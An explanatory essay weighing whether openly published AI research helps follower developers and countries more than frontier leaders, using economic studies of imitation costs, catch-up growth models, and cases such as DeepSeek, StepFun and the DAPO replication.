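# Does open AI research help followers more than leaders?

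## What does the argument claim?

Open publication in artificial intelligence means describing new methods and findings in papers that anyone may read, including competitors. Critics see this as a version of what economists call the free-rider problem. In the strongest form of their argument, a leader (the developer or country at the technical frontier) pays for many experiments to find the few methods that work. When it publishes one of them, a follower (a developer or country trying to catch up) gets the method without paying for the search. The leader already had the method, so it learns nothing from its own paper. Each publication therefore helps the follower catch up without advancing the leader, and a leader that publishes everything ends up funding its rivals' research. The usual example is China, whose AI companies build on the transformer and other methods that Western laboratories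 invented and published.

### What the papers contain, and why companies published them

Developing a large AI model involves spending on exploration and then on a final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Exploration includes training trial models, trying ideas that fail, and testing whether techniques that work on small models still work on large ones. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026), describes the final run as the last step of a long and expensive search. A research paper reports some of what such a search found.

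A typical AI research paper describes a model's design or a change in how to train it, gives the main settings, and compares the result with earlier methods on standard tests. Many papers also report ablations, experiments in which the researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Ablations are especially useful to a competitor because they show which parts of a method matter. Papers from companies rarely include the training data, the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, or a full account of what failed.

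Much of the dispute concerns a few methods. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to the others, and it can do this for many words at once, which suits modern chips. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning improves a system by letting it try a task and rewarding success. An early program from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, played the video game Breakout millions of times and received a reward whenever it scored, as TIME recounted in January 2023. Developers now reward language models in a similar way for correct answers in mathematics and programming. A mixture-of-experts model divides its network into many parts and uses only a few of them for any given word, which saves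 computation. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 37 billion of them at a time.

The habit of publishing AI research came from universities. AI was an academic subject for decades, and Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, traces many of the field's public tools to that history. When technology companies began hiring AI researchers in large numbers, those researchers expected to keep writing papers. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, recalls a time when company researchers gave away their greatest discoveries. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Albergotti that only a few dozen people were then working on AI properly and that most were good friends. In a 2018 passage that Foster quotes, Kai-Fu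 Lee, a former head of Google China, credited the field's "openness and speed" with carrying knowledge beyond a small elite.

By 2022 the custom was under strain. That year DeepMind published Chinchilla, a study showing that developers had trained many of the best models inefficiently and explaining how to get more capability from the same amount of computation. According to TIME, the company's ethics board first discussed whether publishing would be wrong, given that less scrupulous firms could use the result. DeepMind went ahead, partly because others already knew of the effect. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told the magazine that the field would have to start thinking about "the freeloaders", people who read the shared research and add nothing to it. He included nation states among them but declined to name any.

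### Other ways for knowledge to travel

Papers are one of several ways a laboratory's knowledge reaches others. A developer may also release open weights, the trained parameters of a finished model, which give anyone who downloads them the model itself and a view of its architecture. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated conversation from July 2024 with DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, the interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies simply copied the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to build applications. A customer with access to a running model can also collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

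Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that friends told him ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent recruiting emails to nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper. In this case publication helped recruitment, because the paper supplied the names. Knowledge can spread through theft too. Aschenbrenner cites a US indictment that accuses a Google employee of pasting company files into a notes application and exporting them as PDFs.

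Competitors learn from a product launch that the product can be built, even if the developer doesn't explain how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the breaking of the four-minute mile. OpenAI's o1 was the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release, several other laboratories produced their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute.

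A laboratory that stops publishing papers closes only one of these routes. It still sells access to its models, loses staff, and shows with each launch what is possible. Evidence that followers learn from leaders therefore does not show that they learn from papers. The effect of papers is also hard to isolate, because developers such as DeepSeek have often released a model's weights and a detailed paper together.

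### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Imitating a method costs less than inventing it.
2. Publication is what makes imitation cheaper.
3. Followers can use what they read.
4. Followers gain more from a leader's publications than the leader does, counting everything that publishing brings the leader.
5. Relative position matters, and not only the total amount of progress.

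Copying a discovery seems almost by definition cheaper than making it. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), a study of how competitors search for discoveries, observes that only the first inventor pays for the whole process of discovery. A copy may still be expensive, however, and economists have measured the difference in cost between inventing and copying in other industries. Liang thought that technology holds no secrets but that replicating it still takes time and money.

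How much of the saving comes from publication depends on what the follower would have known anyway. If rivals had already noticed the effect that Chinchilla described, the paper saved them less than you might expect from its fame. When Albergotti asked people at the top laboratories how secrecy affects progress, a common answer was that staff move between companies so fast that the research might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees and thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field. The argument about staff moves is more convincing for companies in the same city than for companies on different continents. Liang said that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model included nobody who had returned to China from overseas. Such a team probably learned more from papers and open weights than from what colleagues had learned in earlier jobs.

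Developers who have read about a method may also be unable to apply it. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best international ones to reach the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. This is one founder's rough guess, but the transformer paper was seven years old by then and the Chinchilla paper two. If he was roughly right, either published research left out a good deal or its readers could not yet use all of it.

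Most of the disagreement is over who gains more, and a little arithmetic shows how two sensible people can reach opposite answers. Suppose that the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower 10, and that a new method triples what each gets from a unit. If a university invents the method and publishes it, the leader goes from 100 to 300 and the follower from 10 to 30. The leader was ahead by ten to one and still is, which is the point Epoch AI makes when it says that a trick of equal benefit to both sides leaves a tenfold gap as it was. Now suppose instead that the leader invents the method and keeps it. Its advantage is then 300 to 10, or thirty to one, and publishing brings the ratio back down to ten to one. Critics of publication have this second case in mind. (Both cases assume that the method helps large and small developers in the same proportion, which is not true of every method.)

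The leader has to weigh the advantage it loses by publishing against what it gains. Papers attract recruits and bring corrections from outside, and other researchers may improve on the work and publish their improvements. Liang, whose company DeepSeek was then a follower, said that it lost nothing by publishing and that technical people take pride in seeing others build on their work.

Finally, the gap itself has to matter. Someone who cares only about how soon useful AI arrives would count the follower's saving as a benefit, since nobody has to pay for the same experiments twice. Aschenbrenner thinks the gap matters because a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States a reasonable margin to make extremely capable systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would give it none. Even without rivalry between nations, there is a commercial worry that investors will pay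 for less research if competitors can undercut whoever funded it.

### Firms and countries

"Leader" can mean a company or a country, and a policy that hurts one may not affect the other. OpenAI was a small American laboratory when Google published the transformer, and it built its GPT models on that design (the T stands for transformer). Google therefore gave a future competitor its most important component. The United States lost nothing, because OpenAI was also American, and the country may have gained a second leading developer.

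*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an idealised case in which several domestic laboratories race toward advanced AI. While each keeps its findings private, each has a reason to do extra research simply to beat the others. If all of them publish everything at once, they work from one shared frontier. Each of N laboratories then has a 1/N chance of winning regardless of what it contributes, so the contest between them disappears. The paper acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, but its model leaves that effect out. Sharing findings only among domestic laboratories would, it says, require some limit on foreign access. Such a limit would be hard to achieve, because an ordinary public paper is available abroad on the day it is published.

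A measure can also help the country while hurting the firm. Aschenbrenner argues that a security measure that slows a laboratory by 10% may hurt it against American competitors but still serve the national interest. In a footnote, he jokes that the laboratories share their advances with Chinese researchers, through leaks, but not with American ones.

### Who makes the case

Aschenbrenner makes the main historical claim, that "everything was published" until a couple of years before he wrote. His examples are the basic idea of scaling up transformers on internet text, the Chinchilla results, and mixture-of-experts designs. He uses this to explain why so many companies had fairly good models, which differed mostly because of how much money the companies had raised and how large their computing clusters were. The passage supports the critics because it credits publication with letting many developers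 come close to the frontier. It also gives their opponents a reply, since it implies that compute determines who leads once everyone has the methods. Aschenbrenner is alarmed by espionage and loose talk rather than by papers. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by the time he wrote, and he expected the field to diverge as a result.

The "fast follower" account became popular with DeepSeek's success. Caixin's *China's DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* (2025) reported that Chinese industry insiders attributed the breakthrough to excellent engineering and the advantage of following quickly. Fortune (2025) suggested that AI might join a long list of industries in which fast following had brought China to parity or dominance. Followers can learn from a leader's releases even without a published paper. Jiang Daxin, founder of the Chinese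 startup StepFun, told Caixin that OpenAI "doesn't share its methods" but that each release "proves the approach works". He said Chinese companies could not afford to try several technical routes at once, so they aimed to catch up within six months on the route OpenAI had shown to be good.

Joshua Stein, a policy analyst at a software industry association, made the second-mover case in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He compares DeepSeek's R1 to the second pill in an old pharmacology joke, in which the first pill costs $100 million and the second costs 99 cents. He names distillation from OpenAI's models as the mechanism and describes a wider Chinese campaign of intellectual property theft, but he grants that DeepSeek did innovate and that a market ought to produce cheap alternatives. A more recent article in The Free Press, *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026),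 contrasts the roughly $700 billion that American companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year with Chinese open-weight models, and also blames theft. Both articles share the economic reasoning of the argument against publication, in which one party pays to find a result and another sells it cheaply. But their evidence is about copying and theft, so a reader could accept all of it without concluding that anyone should publish less.

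At least one person among the followers accepts the free-rider description. Liang said that China should become a contributor "instead of freeriding", and that for thirty years its technology companies had treated other people's advances as something that fell from the sky.

### The main replies

Some opponents of the argument accept that followers learn from leaders but reply that leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI argues that laboratories with a great deal of compute read the work of those with little, and hire from them too. Knowledge that one organisation produces and another uses without paying for it is called a spillover. Others think that papers are a minor way for followers to learn, and Epoch AI itself finds distillation the most compelling explanation of how developers with little compute keep up. Still others think that compute determines who leads, regardless of who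 reads whose research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that greater training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. Below the frontier, shared and proprietary techniques mattered much more, so publication could still help a follower that wants a cheap model of last year's quality. The frontier figure also covers only differences among models that already shared the best-known published methods. The transformer is older than every model in the comparison, so its value to followers does not appear in the 10–20% that compute leaves unexplained.

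## Is imitating cheaper than inventing, and does the advantage last?

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which may cost a great deal to discover but very little to pass on. An inventor who sells information to one customer creates a competitor, because the customer can reproduce it at almost no cost. Secrecy only partly prevents imitation, because putting information to productive use reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change firms. Even a private sale is difficult, because buyers cannot tell what the information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

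Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research. The shortfall would be worst in basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research, and the people who build on them rarely pay. He gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests. So does a second inventor who hears of the result and examines chemically related metals. No workable patent law could make all of them pay a fair amount. An AI lab is like the second inventor when it reads about a new training method and tries a variation on it.

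That is an early form of the free-rider argument, but Arrow also made a point in favor of publication. At the start of an investigation nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Each team should then choose its next step knowing what every other team has found, which is impossible when firms keep their results private. Arrow therefore thought that restricting information makes research less efficient, even though firms need some restriction to earn a return on their research. He proposed that governments and other nonprofit bodies pay for much of it.

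The cheaper copying is, the more it discourages invention. Arrow assumed that copying costs almost nothing and did not try to measure the cost.

### What imitation costs

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured the cost of imitation in *Imitation Costs and Patents*. They collected data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries on 48 new products, and compared what each innovator had spent with the cost of legally imitating the product. The ratio of the imitator's cost to the innovator's averaged about 0.65, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Imitation also took about 70% as long as the original development. At those averages, a rival would need $65 million and a little over two years to copy a product that took $100 million and three years to develop.

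The ratio varied widely, falling below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half the products. Products that were cheap to copy also tended to be quick to copy. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation had, even though the imitator was not making something better. In these cases the innovator often had a technical edge in the field. Mansfield attributed this edge to know-how, the detailed knowledge a firm builds up by developing and producing related things. Patents do not disclose it, and rivals cannot easily obtain it for some time. The engineering knowledge needed to keep thousands of chips working together is of this kind, and AI companies rarely describe it in their papers.

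The average is as high as 0.65 because both costs ran from applied research through to the pilot plant, factory equipment and marketing before launch. In a later survey of American firms, Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that applied research made up only 18% of the cost of a new product, specifications 8%, and the prototype or pilot plant 17%. An imitator who could skip all three stages would still have to pay the remaining 57%, for tooling, manufacturing and marketing. A ratio of about two-thirds is roughly what you would expect if imitators avoided most of the early work and little of the rest.

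The 0.65 ratio of imitation cost to invention cost isn't a reliable estimate for AI. According to Epoch AI, developers use more computation on experiments than on the final training run. A paper that let a follower skip most of those experiments could push the ratio well below 0.65, but the follower would save less if it had to repeat many of them to get the method working on its own data and chips.

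Mansfield's sample also contains only products that firms launched, so it would omit any project a firm abandoned because of the prospect of copying. This gap matters for Arrow's argument. Mansfield observed that innovators routinely launch products knowing that others can copy them for two-thirds of the cost or less, and many expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. In addition, 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so their imitation costs are the innovating firms' own estimates.

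### What disclosure adds

Publication and imitation are separate matters, and the patent system offers a rough way to isolate the effect of publication. A patent gives rivals a technical description but also a legal obstacle, while a research paper gives them the description, usually without the obstacle.

Firms surveyed by Mansfield and his colleagues said that each patent had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The effect was larger in drugs (about 30%) than in chemicals (about 10%) or in electronics and machinery (about 7%). Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the patent added less than 20% to the imitator's cost for 23 of 33 products and at least doubled it for six. Competitors copied about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

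The researchers then asked what a patent would have done for products that had none. The median estimate was an increase of about 6% in the cost of imitation, but for two products a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the application would have exposed some of the essential information that the innovator had kept secret. Those two products are the study's closest match to an AI training method that competitors cannot work out by using the finished model. Although there were only two, disclosure could also have helped imitators of the other products a good deal. The estimates for those products combine the help from a patent's description with the hindrance from its legal barrier, so they don't show how much the description alone would have helped.

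In a much larger survey, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) questioned 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. Managers in between two and fourteen industries, depending on the type of innovation, also reported that patents reduced the cost or time of copying. In a disproportionate number of those industries, managers complained that patent documents disclosed too much.

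AI training methods are more like what economists call process innovations, or new ways of making something, than like new products. Levin and colleagues found that managers rated secrecy as more effective for protecting processes (4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7) than products (3.6). The likely reason is that rivals can examine a product once it is sold, but a firm can keep its process secret. This gives some support to the idea that a company that publishes a method gives away something it could have kept.

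The same managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's new process. Publications and technical meetings scored 4.1, the same as taking the rival's product apart and about the same as hiring its researchers. Licensing the technology scored higher, at 4.6, so publications were useful but not outstanding. The rating may understate how much an AI paper helps a competitor, because AI companies published some of their most valuable processes and manufacturers in the 1980s presumably did not. In the survey, industries that learned a lot from publications also tended to learn a lot from informal conversations and hiring, which may be why the effect of papers is so hard to isolate.

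Levin and colleagues asked how much it cost to duplicate an innovation, as a share of the innovator's R&D spending. They left out the costs of factories and marketing, which Mansfield had included.

| Cost of duplicating an unpatented process, as a share of the innovator's R&D cost | Major process (industries) | Typical process (industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 15 | 51 |
| 51–75% | 55 | 58 |
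| 76–100% | 49 | 14 |
| Over 100% | 6 | 4 |
| Timely duplication impossible | 2 | 0 |

Major advances cost more to copy than ordinary ones, and few firms could copy them. The usual estimate was that three to five firms could duplicate a major process and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. If AI is similar, only a handful of well-equipped laboratories benefit from a leader's most important papers, while a larger group can use its routine ones. But important AI methods are sometimes simple to write down, which would weaken this pattern.

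### Why some followers copy more cheaply than others

In the 1980s, Japan was the follower that worried American manufacturers. Mansfield spent two years comparing how firms in the two countries developed new products. Firms in both countries agreed that the Japanese were faster and cheaper, though by less than popular accounts suggested. American firms put the difference at 6% in time and 10% in cost, while Japanese firms put it at 18% and 23%.

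To find where the advantage came from, Mansfield paired 30 American firms with 30 Japanese firms of similar size in the same industry. Each firm reported the average time and cost of the new products it had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Mansfield separated products that used the firm's own technology from those that relied largely on outside technology. Many in the second group imitated other products in important respects.

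Japanese and American firms showed no significant difference in speed or cost when they developed products from their own technology. The Japanese advantage appeared only in products that used outside technology. Japanese firms brought these to market in about 25% less time and for about 50% less money than products based on their own technology, while American firms saved almost no time or money by using outside technology.

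The Americans saved time and money developing such products but lost those savings bringing them to market. They tended to spend heavily on positioning an imitation with customers, while the Japanese were more likely to adapt it technically and cut its production cost. Mansfield concluded that a large part of America's problem was that it didn't use other people's technology as quickly and effectively as Japan did.

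Firms of similar size in the same industries and years got very different savings from outside technology, so the imitation cost ratio depends on the copier as well as on what is copied. A published AI method could likewise save one reader half a development budget and another very little. Chinese industry insiders told Caixin that DeepSeek had succeeded through excellent engineering and quick following, which is the strength Mansfield had found in Japan. His study does not show how the outside technology reached the firms in his sample, though. It could have come through licences, purchases or dismantled products as well as through publications.

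Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989) they argued that a firm's research both produces inventions and keeps the firm able to understand and exploit the inventions of others. The managers whom Levin and colleagues surveyed seem to have agreed, since they rated their own independent research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, above licensing and well above publications. Mansfield likewise observed that firms and countries that spend heavily on research are quick to adopt what others develop, and described research as a window on the outside world. This weakens the argument against publication, because a follower can download a paper for nothing but has to maintain an expensive research staff to get much out of it, and part of that expense belongs in the cost of imitation.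 The argument is stronger when a follower country already has such staff, because it may then gain a great deal from each further paper. Cohen and Levinthal also pointed out that plentiful outside knowledge gives firms a reason to do more research of their own, whereas if they were simply free-riding, they would do less.

### How long a head start lasts

An innovator can profit from being early even if copying is cheap. Levin and colleagues found that managers rated lead time 5.1 out of 7 for protecting a new process, and patents 3.5. The lead time ratings had little connection with how much time or money it took to duplicate an innovation in each industry. A company with a head start can gain experience, lower its costs and win customers while its competitors are still building their versions.

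The averages from these surveys give a rough idea of how much publication shortens a head start. In the earlier example, a product took three years to develop and a rival could copy it in about 2.1. Suppose rivals first need six to twelve months after the launch to find out how it works, which was the usual answer in nine of the ten industries in another Mansfield survey, cited by Levin and colleagues. The innovator then has the market to itself for 2.6 to 3.1 years. Publishing a full description on launch day would reduce that to 2.1 years by removing the time rivals spend finding out. Most of the head start remains because they still have to build the product. A very good description might also speed up the building, and publishing before the launch would shorten the lead further.

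*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the evidence on the advantages and disadvantages of entering a market first. The first firm may keep its technological lead because it gains experience sooner or wins a patent race. It may also secure scarce resources before rivals do, and its customers may find it costly to switch to a later brand. But late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. They may also find a new way into the market when technology changes suddenly, and the established firm may be slow to adapt.

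Only the free-riding in that list has much to do with publishing. A follower can watch which products succeed, take advantage of a shift in technology, or exploit a complacent leader without reading a single paper. Jiang Daxin planned for StepFun to follow, within six months, whichever route OpenAI had shown to be good. That plan depends on the leader settling which technology works. StepFun could still follow it if publication stopped completely, although each step might take longer.

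Later research has cast doubt on the advantage of being first, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the histories of individual markets and found that nearly half of the true pioneers had failed. Earlier researchers had overlooked these failures and often counted a successful follower as the pioneer. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-run profits on average across industries. Lieberman himself now says that first movers do not do well on balance and that industry giants should probably aim to be fast followers.

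The exceptions are more relevant to AI than the average is. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that pioneers have a better chance of lasting success if both the market and the technology change slowly. Consistent with this, a later study found that the European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks had larger market shares and profits, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived. AI changes fast, so by this reasoning an early lead is less likely to last, but a follower's copy also goes out of date quickly. The whole literature measures profits, market share and survival, however, and a company can lose money while remaining at the technical frontier.

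Arrow offered an early explanation of why an established firm might be slow to change, arguing that a monopolist's existing profit weakens its incentive to invent. Suppose an invention would raise a monopolist's annual profit from $100 million to $150 million. The monopolist gains only $50 million by inventing, because the new profit replaces the old. If the industry were competitive, an outside inventor who charged a royalty could collect up to the full $150 million, provided the invention cut costs steeply enough. This reasoning applies better to a leader with a secure position than to one with several rivals close behind.

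### Models of catching up

Growth economists have turned the race between leaders and followers into equations, mostly to explain why poor countries sometimes grow faster than rich ones. The simplest version comes from Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Let T be the level of the best available technology and A the level that the follower actually uses. The follower improves at a rate proportional to the distance between them:

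dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The number φ measures how readily the follower absorbs what is available. Suppose the frontier stood still and the follower kept up its current pace. It would close today's gap in a year if φ is 1 per year, and in six months if φ is 2. Nelson and Phelps assumed that φ rises with education, because well-educated farmers had adopted new techniques sooner. For AI, T can stand for the leader's methods, and publication is one thing that could raise φ.

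The frontier does not stand still. Suppose that T grows at a steady rate g. The follower eventually settles into growing at the same rate, so that its yearly improvement gA equals φ(T − A). Rearranging gives A/T = φ/(φ + g), the follower's level as a share of the leader's. To turn this into a lag, ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Going back τ years shrinks T by a factor of e^(−gτ), and setting that factor equal to φ/(φ + g) gives

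τ = ln(1 + g/φ)/g

With g at 0.5 a year, which compounds to growth of about 65%, the formula gives these results:

| Frontier growth g | Absorption rate φ | Lag in months | Follower's level as share of leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.7 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 89% |

Doubling φ from 1 to 2 shortens the lag by more than four months, and doubling it again shortens it by about two and a half more. The lag never reaches zero, however large φ becomes, because the follower in this model only absorbs the leader's advances, and its progress stops as the gap closes. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether followers overtake leaders, since its assumptions rule that out.

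In the model, a burst of catching up does not mean that the follower will overtake the leader. Suppose that φ jumps from 1 to 2, perhaps because a leader starts publishing more. The follower grows faster than the leader for a while as its relative level climbs from 67% towards 80%, and it completes half of that climb in a little over three months. Its growth soon falls back to the leader's rate, and the lag becomes constant again, though shorter than before. A straight-line extrapolation from those first months would wrongly predict that the follower was about to take the lead.

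A follower's lag in months can also shrink while its gap in capability grows. If φ stays at 1 and the frontier's growth rate doubles to 1, the lag falls from 9.7 months to 8.3, but the follower drops from 67% of the leader's level to 50%. This happens because each month of lag represents a larger gap in capability when the leader is moving faster. We therefore learn little from a report that a rival has narrowed the lag by a month or two unless we also know how fast the frontier moved in the meantime.

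In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1997), Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin model a leading country that invents new kinds of product and a follower that pays to copy them. Copying is cheaper than inventing at first, but its cost rises because the follower copies the easiest ideas first. This slows the follower's growth, and it usually settles some distance behind the leader. It can catch up completely if its underlying conditions, such as its institutions or research productivity, are better than the leader's. It then has nothing left to copy, so it starts inventing, and the old leader begins to copy from it. Barro and Sala-i-Martin also found a version of Arrow's problem. If inventors cannot charge foreigners who copy them, the leader has too little incentive to invent and the follower has too much incentive to copy.

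A follower can also overtake the leader without first catching up. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, describes how. A major new technology is at first no better than the old one is for experienced producers. The leading country has years of practice with the old technology and pays high wages, so it has no reason to switch. The lagging country has less experience to lose, and its low wages make the new technology profitable there from the start. If the new technology eventually proves more productive, the lagging country takes the lead. This requires a large wage gap, and experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new. Access to the leader's ideas plays no special part, because both countries can know about the new technology and only the lagging one finds it worth adopting at first.

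### Which assumptions fit AI poorly

All three models need care when the leader and follower are AI developers. Nelson and Phelps use a single level of technology, but an AI developer's results depend on both its methods and its compute. A follower could close the gap in methods and still trail because it has fewer chips. So the lag formula applies at best to methods, and a measured lag between two companies' models also reflects their hardware. The equation also implies that the further behind a follower is, the more it gains each year from the frontier. This is plausible for a large laboratory with good researchers, but not for a small one that cannot afford the experiments needed to make a new method work, which is consistent with the literature on absorptive capacity.

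Barro and Sala-i-Martin assume that inventions accumulate and that old ones stay useful. Many AI methods replace their predecessors, so a company that starts today can adopt the transformer without first mastering the network designs it displaced. Skipping stages makes catching up cheaper than their model suggests. Imitation costs could still rise in AI for a different reason. Once a follower has absorbed everything that leaders have published, it has to rediscover what they kept to themselves or obtain it by other means.

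The conditions for leapfrogging look weak so far. Compute is a major cost for AI developers, so low wages are less of an advantage than they were in textiles or steel. Leaders also haven't been slow to move on from old methods. OpenAI was among the leaders when it released o1, the first reasoning model, and chips bought for one generation of methods can generally be used for the next. A shortage of chips may act roughly as low wages did, because a developer with little compute has more reason to adopt methods that save it. But that would help a follower overtake the leader only if the leader ignored those methods for some time.

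The assumption that matters most for publication is that followers have no effect on the frontier. In the Nelson–Phelps equation, the frontier's growth rate g is fixed, so a higher φ can only help the follower and doesn't slow total progress. If Arrow was right about incentives, however, raising φ lowers g, because a leader whose discoveries leak faster will spend less on making them. Suppose that publishing doubles φ from 1 to 2 but lowers g from 0.5 to 0.4. The follower's lag falls from 9.7 months to about 5.5, but the frontier moves more slowly, and after a little over two years the follower is less advanced than it would have been under secrecy. If publication instead speeds up the leader, because outsiders correct and extend its work, the follower gains from both a higher φ and a faster frontier. The leader may also end up more advanced than it would have been under secrecy, though with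 a rival closer behind.

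## How much does a published AI method save a rival?

Before training a language model, a developer must choose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and a batch size, which is how much text the model processes in each step. A learning rate that is too high can make training break down, and one that is too low slows it. Nobody can afford to train a very large model dozens of times to compare settings, so developers look for rules that let them use results from small models to choose settings for large ones.

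Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, searched for such a rule. Most of them worked at StepFun, Jiang Daxin's company, and Jiang was a co-author. They trained 3,700 models from scratch with different settings, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and cost over $1 million. The result fits on two lines. For a model with N parameters (leaving out those that encode its vocabulary) and D tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of one, the best learning rate η and batch size B are about

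η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues also trained 120 models of that size to find the best settings directly. The formula's settings came within 0.1% of the best loss, the standard measure of prediction error. Anyone who reads the paper can work out these settings on a calculator.

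A rival that reads the paper saves what it would have spent on its own narrower search, not the full million dollars, because few companies would have trained all 3,700 models. It may also have had a decent rule already, since the formulas that OpenAI published in 2020 and DeepSeek published in 2024 both came within 1% of the best loss in the same comparison. An improvement of just under 1% can be worth a fair amount of computation on a large run, but the benefit is smaller than the cost of the research suggests.

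### Failed runs and doubt

In reinforcement learning, a design choice can work in a short test but make training unstable in a longer one, so discovering the failure can take a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore tested choices in stages. It began with runs of up to 4,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and trained for longer only when a choice proved stable. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether each component mattered by removing it in a separate run of 16,000 chip-hours.

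According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at $2 an hour. Readers learn which choices still work in a long run and how to predict a run's later results from its early ones, so they can abandon a bad run sooner.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" but extremely hard to do something new and risky. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes him in explaining how DeepSeek produced R1 so soon after OpenAI announced o1. The researcher Dan Hendrycks thought that o1 itself "did most of the heavy lifting", because it showed that reinforcement learning could make language models reason well. He added that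 replication is much easier when people know which dead ends to avoid. An unnamed speaker at a Chinese venture capital meeting said that followers need only a tenth of the compute that explorers do, though this seems to have been a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

OpenAI had not published o1's training method. Hendrycks believed that the details had leaked slowly through San Francisco parties and other channels, so the saving came mostly from the product launch and gossip. When a product shows that a method works, a paper only saves rivals the work of figuring out how to apply it. StepFun's formula is different because nobody could work it out by using a finished model.

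### What the reader still pays for

Second Thoughts lists the steps that remain for a company that wants its own reasoning model. The company has to work out a detailed approach to reinforcement learning and write software to carry it out. It then tests the approach on a small model and tries many variations before risking a full-scale run.

Some of this work recurs with every new model, even for a team using its own recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a fully open model, gives an example. When the team fine-tuned the model on example answers, it tried four learning rates because it could not predict from theory which would suit that model. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The team spent another 12 hours on evaluation and checks. A later stage needed only about 18 hours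 of training but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The expense is small for a large company, but a published recipe does not remove the delays.

The follower must also pay for its own final training run. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a leader's methods on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with them, while the leader kept advancing. The run also requires data and substantial engineering. For example, DeepSeek wrote software that let the chips training its V3 model compute and exchange data at the same time. A rival that reads the description still has to build a version that works on its own chips and network.

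### What papers leave out

In early 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results from its published method, GRPO. In GRPO, a model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had also used. They report in *DAPO* (2025) that their first attempt scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with DeepSeek's 47.

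They found several problems. The model's answers to a given question became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring alternatives. Penalties for overlong answers sometimes punished sound reasoning. Fixing these problems and adjusting how much long answers counted raised the score to 42. They then discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because these contributed nothing to training. This raised the score to 50. The improved method needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

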